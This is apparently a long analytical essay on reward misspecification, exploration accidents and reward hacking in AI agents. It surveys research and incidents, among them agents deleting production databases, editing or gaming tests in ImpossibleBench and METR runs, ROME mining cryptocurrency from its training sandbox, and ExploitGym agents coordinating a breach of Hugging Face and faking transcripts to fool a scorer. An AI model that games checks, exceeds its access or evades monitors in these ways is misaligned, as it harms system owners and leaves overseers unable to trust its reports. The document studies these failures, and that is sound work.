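Even AIXI, the perfect planner, can stop exploring before it has tried everything. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified planner that can take a safe action worth 0.5 or test an unfamiliar one. The planner assigns a 50% chance to the unfamiliar action never paying. It spreads the other 50% over possible dates from which the action would pay 1 every time, with early dates more likely. With a discount rate of 0.9, testing at the first step raises the planner's expected value from 0.5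 to about 0.59. But if a test at step 100 fails, another test is worth less than 0.46, which is below the value of the safe action, so the planner stops exploring. It risks missing something good by stopping, but it also avoids having to try everything.

Developers of current language-model agents don't aim for asymptotic optimality either, and an agent with frozen parameters isn't exploring in order to learn. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal for learners, but it doesn't predict what current systems will do.

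### How small risks add up

An ordinary learner doesn't have to try everything to have an accident. If each exploratory action has a probability *p* of doing irreversible damage, independently of the others, the chance of at least one accident in *n* actions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Exploratory actions | 1 in 10,000 does damage | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
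| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 39% | 4.9% |

To keep the risk of an accident below 1% over 50,000 actions, designers would need an accident rate below about one in five million actions. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, they would have to see about 15 million actions in a row without an accident.

A learner usually becomes more careful with experience, but that may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes between the average chance of catastrophe per step and the total chance over all steps. Suppose the risk is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. By the millionth step, the risk per step is about one in a million, but the learner has only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long. If the risks were instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on,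 the learner would have a 50% chance of surviving forever.

Broad access affects both how often accidents happen and how much harm they do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, for 2,211 runs in all. In 15.2% of runs, the agent took an unauthorised action with side effects, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting somebody it shouldn't have. The rate was about twice as high in tasks with several connected tools or interdependent items as in tasks with independent items. Every task contained a deliberate trap, so everyday rates are probably lower, but the comparison supports the idea that more connections mean more accidents.

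The expected loss is roughly *n* × *p* × *c*, where *c* is the average damage per accident. If wider access doubles the accident rate and makes each accident 1,000 times as damaging, because the agent works on a live database instead of a copy, the expected loss rises 2,000-fold.

### Is random behaviour mostly harmless?

The opposing view is that random behaviour in a complicated world mostly achieves nothing. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there. The argument is good when the learner is typing at a command line. Random typing on a 30-key keyboard would produce a particular eight-character command about once in 660 billion attempts, and nearly all the other attempts would produce error messages.

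The argument is weaker when most of the available actions do something. A robot's motors respond to whatever numbers the network sends, and an agent choosing at random from a menu is as likely to pick "delete" as any other option. A pretrained model can also already produce valid commands, so far more of its mistakes take effect. The risk of accidents may therefore be highest at intermediate skill, when an agent can operate powerful tools but can't yet reliably predict what they will do.

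### Robots that break while learning

Exploration can cause damage even when the reward is correct. In one simulated test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a robot on an island had to reach a goal without touching the water, which would break it. The reward matched what the designers wanted, and the robot could observe its distance from the water. Both learning algorithms eventually solved the task, but each entered the water more than 100 times first. A laboratory training either one on physical robots would have needed more than 100 replacements.

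Accidents can also happen after training. In another game, the designers moved a bridge over lava by one square after the agents had finished training. The agents then behaved erratically, sometimes heading straight for the lava. Again the reward was correct, but the agents had learned a route that no longer existed.

Designers of physical robots plan for such damage. According to *Shaping in Practice* (2017), a hopping robot can be damaged when it falls during failed attempts, so such robots explore cautiously and usually stay close to behaviour they already know. The paper's solution was to add temporary mechanical "training wheels", which made hopping easier to learn. The robot gets no reward for the falls that damage it.

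In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) report that their four-legged robot, which costs about $2,200, can learn to walk from scratch in about an hour. They designed it to withstand the substantial wear that exploration causes and to be easy to repair. The reward may play a small part in this wear. The standard simulated version penalises large movements and can also penalise strong contact forces, but the physical robot's reward is underspecified, counting only progress in the required direction and omitting the robot's condition. A more complete reward would probably reduce the wear but not prevent it, because the earliest flailing happens before the reward has had much chance to influence behaviour.

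### Software agents with write access

Deployed coding agents have also caused accidents. They usually aren't exploring in the technical sense, but the same arithmetic applies to any action with a small risk of damage.

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) mention that the agent had run unauthorised commands. They argue that such failures come partly from an inability to follow instructions and reason about the setting. There may be other causes, but the paper doesn't link the deletion to a reward the agent was pursuing.

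An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, is clearer evidence of plain error. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted its production database and backups in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that customers lost reservations and that some rental companies had no records for people arriving to collect their cars.

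The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login details. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. The article also mentions a misread instruction to clean up unused resources, but the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything. A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the guess fits what happened. No published account shows that a reward was involved. Training on completed tasks may have made the agent too ready to act without checking, but a reward that placed great value on the database wouldn't by itself have corrected the agent's false belief about what the deletion would affect.

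Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains why one mistake did so much damage. The agent found an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad permissions. The cloud provider's system didn't require confirmation, and it stored the backups on the same volume as the data. The most recent usable backup was months old.

In two other reported cases, an agent was wrong about what a command would affect. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports in the Russian technology press that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that point to another location. An agent that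 treats a junction as an ordinary folder can delete the files in that other location. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion allegedly took 103 seconds. Both errors can be explained without an incomplete reward.

Al Hasan and Biswas screened a wider sample of 16,586 issues that users had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use. They rated 326 of these high or critical, and 170 involved data loss. In one case, an agent set up an oversized database and duplicate services, and six months later the developer discovered a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. People report failures far more often than uneventful sessions, so these figures show what kinds of accidents happen but not how often.

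An incomplete reward could still make such accidents more common. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for when an agent completes a harmless task but causes unintended damage along the way. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal included an unauthorised change. A reward that checked only the goal would have given those runs full reward, so training on it would reinforce the careless behaviour along with the useful work.

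### Asking before trying

An agent can avoid many traps if somebody who knows where they are helps it explore. Cohen and colleagues built such an agent, called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn enough from watching. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of being a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee handed control to the mentor about 7% of the time. On average, it did better than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

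Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. The result holds only if the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations and what it learns in one situation applies to similar ones. The guarantee also weakens quickly as it takes more numbers to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound on average loss per step falls to about 3% of its starting value after a million steps with one number, but only to about 53% with ten.

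*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a method for robots that gives irreversible states a lower reward than any other state and has the robot request human intervention. This addresses problems with both the reward and the exploration. But the human can help only if the agent asks. By its own account, the PocketOS agent guessed what the deletion would do when it should have asked first.

### Why accidents tend to stay local

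None of these accidents came close to catastrophe. An agent that deletes a database by mistake has no reason to delete the next one or to stop people from restoring the data. Large disasters also usually require several safeguards to fail. If five independent safeguards each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing on a random error, all five would fail on average once in 10 billion errors, so 10,000 errors would have about a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. A skilled agent could do far more damage because it could look for a way past each safeguard.

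That calculation holds only if the safeguards are present and independent. PocketOS lacked independent safeguards, so a single call was enough to cause the damage. If people gave even an unskilled agent similar access to a power grid or a chemical plant, a simple error could cause a much larger disaster.

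## What experiments show as learners grow more capable

Agents usually have fewer accidents as they learn, but they may also get better at exploiting gaps in the reward. To measure this, researchers train an agent on a proxy reward and separately score it on a true reward, which represents what they want. They then make the agent more capable and check whether the two scores still rise together.

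### Larger networks and flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine flawed rewards in four simulations: highway traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. In each simulation, their largest network was 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

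| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Rewards high average speed instead of short journeys | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Sudden fall |
| COVID-19 | Penalises damage to health too little | No fall |
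| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No fall |
| Diabetes | Counts health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Fall, but not sudden |

In the traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Suppose 20 cars are travelling on the highway at 20 metres per second. If another car merges, all 21 cars travel at an average of 18. If it stops on the ramp instead, its speed counts as zero, but the average is still 400/21, or about 19. Stopping therefore earns a higher proxy reward, even though the passengers in the stopped car never reach their destination.

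Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning, because the larger ones behaved in a qualitatively different way. The proxy and true rewards were also positively correlated in most of the simulations, so checking the correlation would usually have reassured the designer. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector did worse than chance or only slightly better on at least one task.

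Making agents more capable in other ways could also lower the true reward. Longer training in Riverraid first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true one, although larger networks hadn't lowered it. Finer control over a car's acceleration left the proxy reward roughly constant but reduced the true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, slightly reduced the true reward.

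A lower true reward doesn't always mean harm, however. The car stuck on the ramp is a much clearer failure than the COVID or diabetes results. The larger COVID policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored badly because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see many sick people. The larger diabetes policies reduced the patient's risk but cost more overall. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, they must have used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit they prevented, which some patients would happily pay for.

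### How true reward rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI (2022), measured the same effect in language models. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. Then they optimised a language model against one of these imitations and tracked its scores from both the imitation and the original.

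They used two methods. Best-of-*n* writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the policy from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference that appears in Marklund and colleagues' theorem. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, these formulas fit the true score:

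$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constant α reflects how much the true score gains from optimisation, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors eat into that gain. Both depend on the reward model, and α and β take different values for the two methods. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are invented values, the formula for reinforcement learning gives:

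| Distance *d* | Divergence *d*² | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The true score peaks where ln *d* = α/β − 1 and falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. For best-of-*n*, it falls back to its starting level at twice the peak distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Best-of-*n* applies fairly weak optimisation pressure, though. If the true score peaked at 1,000 answers per question, the formula implies that it would not fall back to its starting level until about 50 billion.

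Unlike Pan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that larger learners didn't game the reward more. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better. But its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was about as large. Larger reward models and more preference data both improved the true score, so the quality of the reward mattered more in this experiment than the size of the learner. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both models could only write answers, whereas a larger network in the traffic simulation could discover a new kind of action, such as parking on the ramp.

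*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so a designer can't use their formula to work out how many comparisons would make a given amount of optimisation safe.

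### Loopholes in scores, cameras and physics

Controlled experiments test flaws that researchers planted or expected. The 26 firsthand accounts in *AI Finds A Way* show many other kinds of flaw.

Some agents exploited the scoring rule, as the boat in CoastRunners did. In a combat game, agents earned reward for damaging enemies whose shields could recover, so they let the shields recover and attacked again instead of finishing the fight. An agent playing Pokémon earned reward for seeing new screens, so it stayed near animated flowers and water, which kept producing slightly different images.

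Other learners exploited the people judging them or the simulator they were trained in. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and a person judged from video whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away with it. After the researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving, the players learned other behaviors that the physics engine unintentionally allowed. The seekers rode on top of boxes, and the hiders pushed ramps through the new walls.

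These accounts show that small networks with no knowledge of people can find loopholes that experts missed, though they don't measure how often gaming happens. The loopholes depended on how the simulated environment was built. The hiders could run away only because the playing area was endless, and the seekers could ride on boxes only because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

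### Language models in the old gridworlds

Today's agents start out knowing far more than the agents in those accounts did. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether this knowledge helps by giving language models text versions of the games from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They showed each model the grid and the available actions, but not the game's purpose or scoring rules, because a description might have reminded the model of the published tests.

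In Boat Race, the agent earns visible reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, while the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini settled into stepping back and forth over a single arrow, which earned a visible reward of 9.4 and a true reward of 12.7. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an Alibaba model that reasons at length before acting, completed laps and earned a visible reward of 24.1 and a true reward of 48.4. GPT-5-mini's habit was therefore poor even by the visible reward, and a better optimiser of that reward would also have served the designers better.

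A model can also score well by accident. In a game that tested whether models accept shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

Some of these failures are less surprising given that the models weren't told the purpose of the game. When Çağatan and Zhao told a second Qwen model, which doesn't reason at length, to complete laps, its true reward in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. That is still less than half of what the reasoning model achieved without being told.

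They then trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. The model plays a game several times from the same start, and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. Besides Boat Race, they used Absent Supervisor, in which the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only while a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to avoid the shortcut at all times.

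| Game | Model size | Visible reward after training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | About 25 | About 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | About 40 | About 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 and 14 billion | About 22 | About 0 |

One of the three 7-billion-parameter runs in Absent Supervisor stalled and is not in the table. Çağatan and Zhao reported the 14-billion-parameter runs in both games before training had fully converged because they lacked funds. The results still show that more training on the visible reward didn't repair either failure. The models kept taking the shortcut when nobody was watching and going back and forth over the arrow.

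But the true reward in Absent Supervisor rose as models grew, from near zero for the two smallest to about 25 for the largest. The gap between the visible and true rewards stayed at about 15 points from 7 to 14 billion parameters. All four models had scored very badly on both rewards before training. The agents became more useful but still ignored what the visible reward left out, which is weaker evidence of danger than a collapse in the true reward would be.

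Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. A language model understands the grid well enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, and training reinforces that behaviour before the model tries the safe route. They tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, and showing it ten past steps instead of two, but none of these solved the problem. A small reward for randomness in the model's choice of words had no effect, and a large one produced gibberish.

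A pretrained model can search less widely than a beginner because it quickly finds something good enough. This narrower search might keep it from finding a complicated harmful strategy, as the argument about local optima predicts, but it also kept these models from learning the behaviour the designers wanted.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Programming offers a more realistic setting, since developers often reward coding agents for passing automatic tests. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered such tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. For example, the instructions might describe a function whose correct answer is 2, while the test accepts only 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong.

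ImpossibleBench altered 349 repair tasks from real software projects and 103 self-contained puzzles. Each task had one version with a wrong expected answer and another with two contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repair tasks with a wrong answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but on only 2.9% of the puzzles with a wrong answer.

Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text, so it passed two tests that required different error codes. Other solutions checked for the test and handled it differently, or counted how many times the test had called them and returned a different answer on the second call.

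These percentages don't apply to ordinary work, where most tests are right and an honest solution exists. They show what a model does when honesty guarantees failure. Small changes to the setting also had large effects:

| Change | Models | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, contradictory puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, contradictory puzzles | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
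| Stricter instructions, contradictory repair tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, contradictory repair tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call a person, contradictory repair tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a person, contradictory repair tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to call a person reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. Still, GPT-5's drop from 54% to 9% suggests that it often cheated because it was repeatedly told to try again, not because it was determined to pass by any means. An agent that gets no reward for admitting failure would face the same pressure during training.

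More capable models generally cheated more on these tasks, except in the Claude family, where the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the cheating.

### More access, more ways to cheat

Zhong and colleagues also varied the models' access to the tests, which helps to separate the effect of access from that of capability. When they hid the tests from the same models, successful cheating fell almost to zero. Letting models read the tests but not change them reduced cheating by less. This worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop models from writing code that recognised a particular test.

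Richer tools, by contrast, generally increased cheating. On the repair tasks, models with a text editor and other tools solved more of the original problems than models with only a basic command line, but they also cheated more on the impossible ones. On the puzzles, most models cheated more when they had tools, even when the tools made their honest work worse. Zhong and colleagues suspect that this happened because developers had trained the models mostly with tools. If so, the tools gave the models more opportunities to cheat and also made the test resemble the training in which the models had learned to chase a passing score.

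Limiting access by hiding the tests also reduced the models' success on the original tasks. Agents may also look for a way around a limit. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) reports that agents had been finding answers on GitHub. When the developers of Qwen blocked certain actions there, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands, much as we would expect from the argument about patched failures.

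### From o3 to the models of 2026

The impossible tasks were built to provoke cheating, but models also cheated on tasks with honest solutions. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on a large set of software tasks. On a smaller set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, in at least 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks it cheated every time. METR suggests that the model may have cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program, but those tasks were also harder and used different software.

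In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program. The program o3 wrote searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer and disabled part of the timing. METR then asked the model ten times whether its plan respected the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had no concept of what its designers intended, a model like o3 can describe the intention correctly and still act against it.

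Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts, and Rogero reproduces the results. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the designer likely intended. With 20 runs each, these differences are too small to rank the prompts. The strict instructions in ImpossibleBench may have worked better because they told the model to stop and explain the problem instead of cheating.

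Several measurements from 2026 are just as high:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode, according to Rogero.
- The software company Cursor had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of repair tasks. Rogero reports that in 63% of the successful runs, the reviewer judged that the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.
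- Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied 103 runs by Qwen3.5-27B on impossible programming tasks, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. They drew these runs from an existing collection, so the share may not be typical of the model.

These figures don't form a trend. One counts attempts, another counts successes, and the third comes from tasks with no honest solution. The Cursor figure also depends on the setting, because looking up a published fix is cheating in a test but normal practice for a programmer.

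Rogero concludes that the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed, but that their methods of cheating have become more sophisticated. He reports that more capable models generally cheated more in Cursor's comparison, except for OpenAI's GPT models. In another comparison, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less overall.

One possible explanation is that more capable models get stuck less often, so they have fewer occasions to cheat. Suppose a weak model solves 30% of its tasks honestly and cheats on a fifth of the rest, or 14% of all tasks. A stronger model solves 80% honestly and cheats on half of the rest, or 10% of all tasks. The stronger model cheats less overall, even though it is far more likely to cheat when it gets stuck. Cheating would therefore fall with capability on a test made of solvable tasks and rise on a test made of impossible ones. Rogero cites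 a benchmark result that fits this explanation. Models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes resumed cheating on harder versions.

Models also differ in training as well as capability. Developers can train a newer model to cheat less, as the results for the Claude family suggest, or train it harder on flawed rewards. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tested what o3 does when human instructions conflict with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as training went on. This fits Finnveden's argument about agents that learn to predict the rater.

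### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) suggests that a model that learns to cheat on tests may also do worse things. Anthropic trained a model with reinforcement learning in settings where it could earn reward by cheating, and it learned to do so. According to Rogero, the model then became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt the systems that monitored it and sabotage safety research. He gives no rates for these behaviours, so his account doesn't show how large the increase was.

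This kind of spread doesn't follow from the arguments about optimal policies, because sabotaging safety research earned the model no reward on its programming tasks. A more natural explanation is that training changed the model's general habits, since a network that learns to ignore what people want in one setting may do so in others. If that is right, an incomplete reward can lead to harm that no one would predict by analyzing the reward.

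Anthropic then trained the model on human feedback, a standard way to correct bad behaviour. This removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A method called inoculation prompting worked better. During training, the developers told the model that cheating was acceptable, so it could cheat without going against its instructions. The model still learned to exploit the tests, but this led to much less bad behaviour elsewhere. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why this works and that later research found gaps, including particular contexts that brought the bad behaviour back.

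Punishing the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating is riskier. METR warns that this rewards cheating in ways the monitor can't detect, and suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring program instead. Meek and colleagues left the training unchanged. They found a pattern of activity inside the network that accompanies decisions to cheat, and they limited it while the model worked. This reduced cheating considerably without a comparable loss of ability, and the effect carried over from programming to tasks in ordinary language.

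### Cheating outside a test

Most of the cheating in these experiments did no damage beyond a false score. METR considered what it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)". The resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways, and o3 described its tricks in its output. METR could imagine the same behaviour causing serious harm, but only in situations it found rather contrived.

The danger grows when nobody notices the cheating. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as monitors to look for cheating in other agents' records. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cases on puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on repair tasks, where the code was more complicated. In one case, a monitor accepted an agent's claim that it had kept an outdated setting so that older programs would still work, although its instructions were to replace that setting. A trick that gets code past a test can also be dangerous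 if it stays in the finished software. An object that counts as equal to any text does little harm in an error message, but if a program used it to check passwords, anybody could log in.

Rogero reports that the research organisation Transluce searched records of real programming sessions for cases where agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a case that was flagrant or had serious consequences. At that rate, a programmer running ten sessions a day would encounter one about every five working days.

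## What agents with real access have done

Most of the cheating in experiments led to nothing worse than a false score. Since late 2025, developers, governments and victims have recorded agents acting on live networks and other people's systems. These cases are more relevant to the dispute than laboratory tests, but harder to interpret, because an incomplete reward is only one of several possible causes.

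### Mining during a training run

*Let It Flow* (Wang et al., 2025) describes ROME, a coding agent based on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Wang and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from other systems. Automatic tests checked the result of each task.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs, and they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had started these actions itself. It had opened a remote-access connection from a cloud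 server to an outside address and used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

The harm was mostly wasted resources. The mining took computing power away from training and raised its cost. The outside connection could have weakened the team's control, but the team describes no damage to anyone else.

The mining and outside connections apparently weren't instrumental to the agent's task, although the team calls them "instrumental side effects". By the team's own account, no prompt asked for them and the tasks didn't require them. Mined coins also don't help a program pass its tests, so the agent doesn't seem to have been gathering resources to do its task better.

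Imitation is a more plausible explanation. Before reinforcement learning, the developers trained ROME on about 500 billion tokens of code and other text, then on about 300 billion tokens of recorded behaviour, much of it from stronger models working in sandboxes. Programmers often open remote connections, and public code includes mining software. An agent that has learned to imitate such material will occasionally produce the same commands where nobody wants them.

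Reinforcement learning may then have strengthened the behavior by accident. Plain REINFORCE multiplies the update for every action in an attempt, or at least every action before the reward arrives, by the same return. If an agent mines some cryptocurrency and then passes the tests, training makes the mining more likely too. ROME's algorithm assigns credit to separate stretches of the interaction, which may reduce this effect without removing it.

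On either explanation, the incomplete reward allowed the behaviour but didn't motivate it. A reward based on test results has no term for network traffic or wasted processor time, so it wouldn't discourage either. To find out whether reinforcement learning made the acts more common, the team would have to give ROME the same tasks before and after that stage and count how often the acts occurred. *Let It Flow* includes no such comparison. It also doesn't give the amount mined or the number of affected runs, so readers can't tell whether the episodes were rare accidents or a regular pattern among the more than a million recorded attempts ROME trained on.

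### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest recorded case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks tests whether a model can break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others and from the internet.

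*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a software store that many of the agents shared. Other agents found the message and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

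According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and copied credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They went from controlling one machine to having high-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

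This is clearly damage to other people's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. But the agents did not destroy what they reached. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored what it could do.

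### A scorer that did not exist

Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents recognised the attack was out of scope and unethical, and that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune, however, reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test and may not even have considered this cheating. OpenAI's report also describes a search for solutions.

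The agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, so they no longer needed the answers. However, they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find other agents' test runs on Hugging Face, and these might have revealed how to fool the scorer. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the agents' first requests concerning Hugging Face were for published material about the tasks, and the attack came later.

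OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, any agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it had already worked out. The attack therefore gained the agents nothing and was not the best policy under the real score, so it is little evidence about which behaviour an incomplete reward makes optimal. But the agents had been told to use only the specified weakness, so the attack is much better evidence about whether a trained system will pursue a score against its instructions, and whether it can carry out a long plan to do so.

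Some of what the agents attempted matches the two kinds of reward tampering that Everitt and colleagues defined, though nobody had planted these ideas as part of an experiment. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in a form of input tampering, altering the record of their own actions so that the scorer would see a legitimate solution. About 7% of the transcripts contained such faked records, although all those that the investigators found were small tests. Other agents looked for ways to change the grading process itself, which is closer to reward function tampering.

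These agents differ from the one in Cohen's argument, which covers its camera with a card and then gathers resources to keep the card in place. They were trying to pass particular tasks, and their reasoning about altering transcripts concerned the automatic scorer, not the people running the test. When Hugging Face withdrew their access, some of the remaining agents noted that their logins had stopped working and waited. But many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same time early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, so nobody knows what they would have done with more time.

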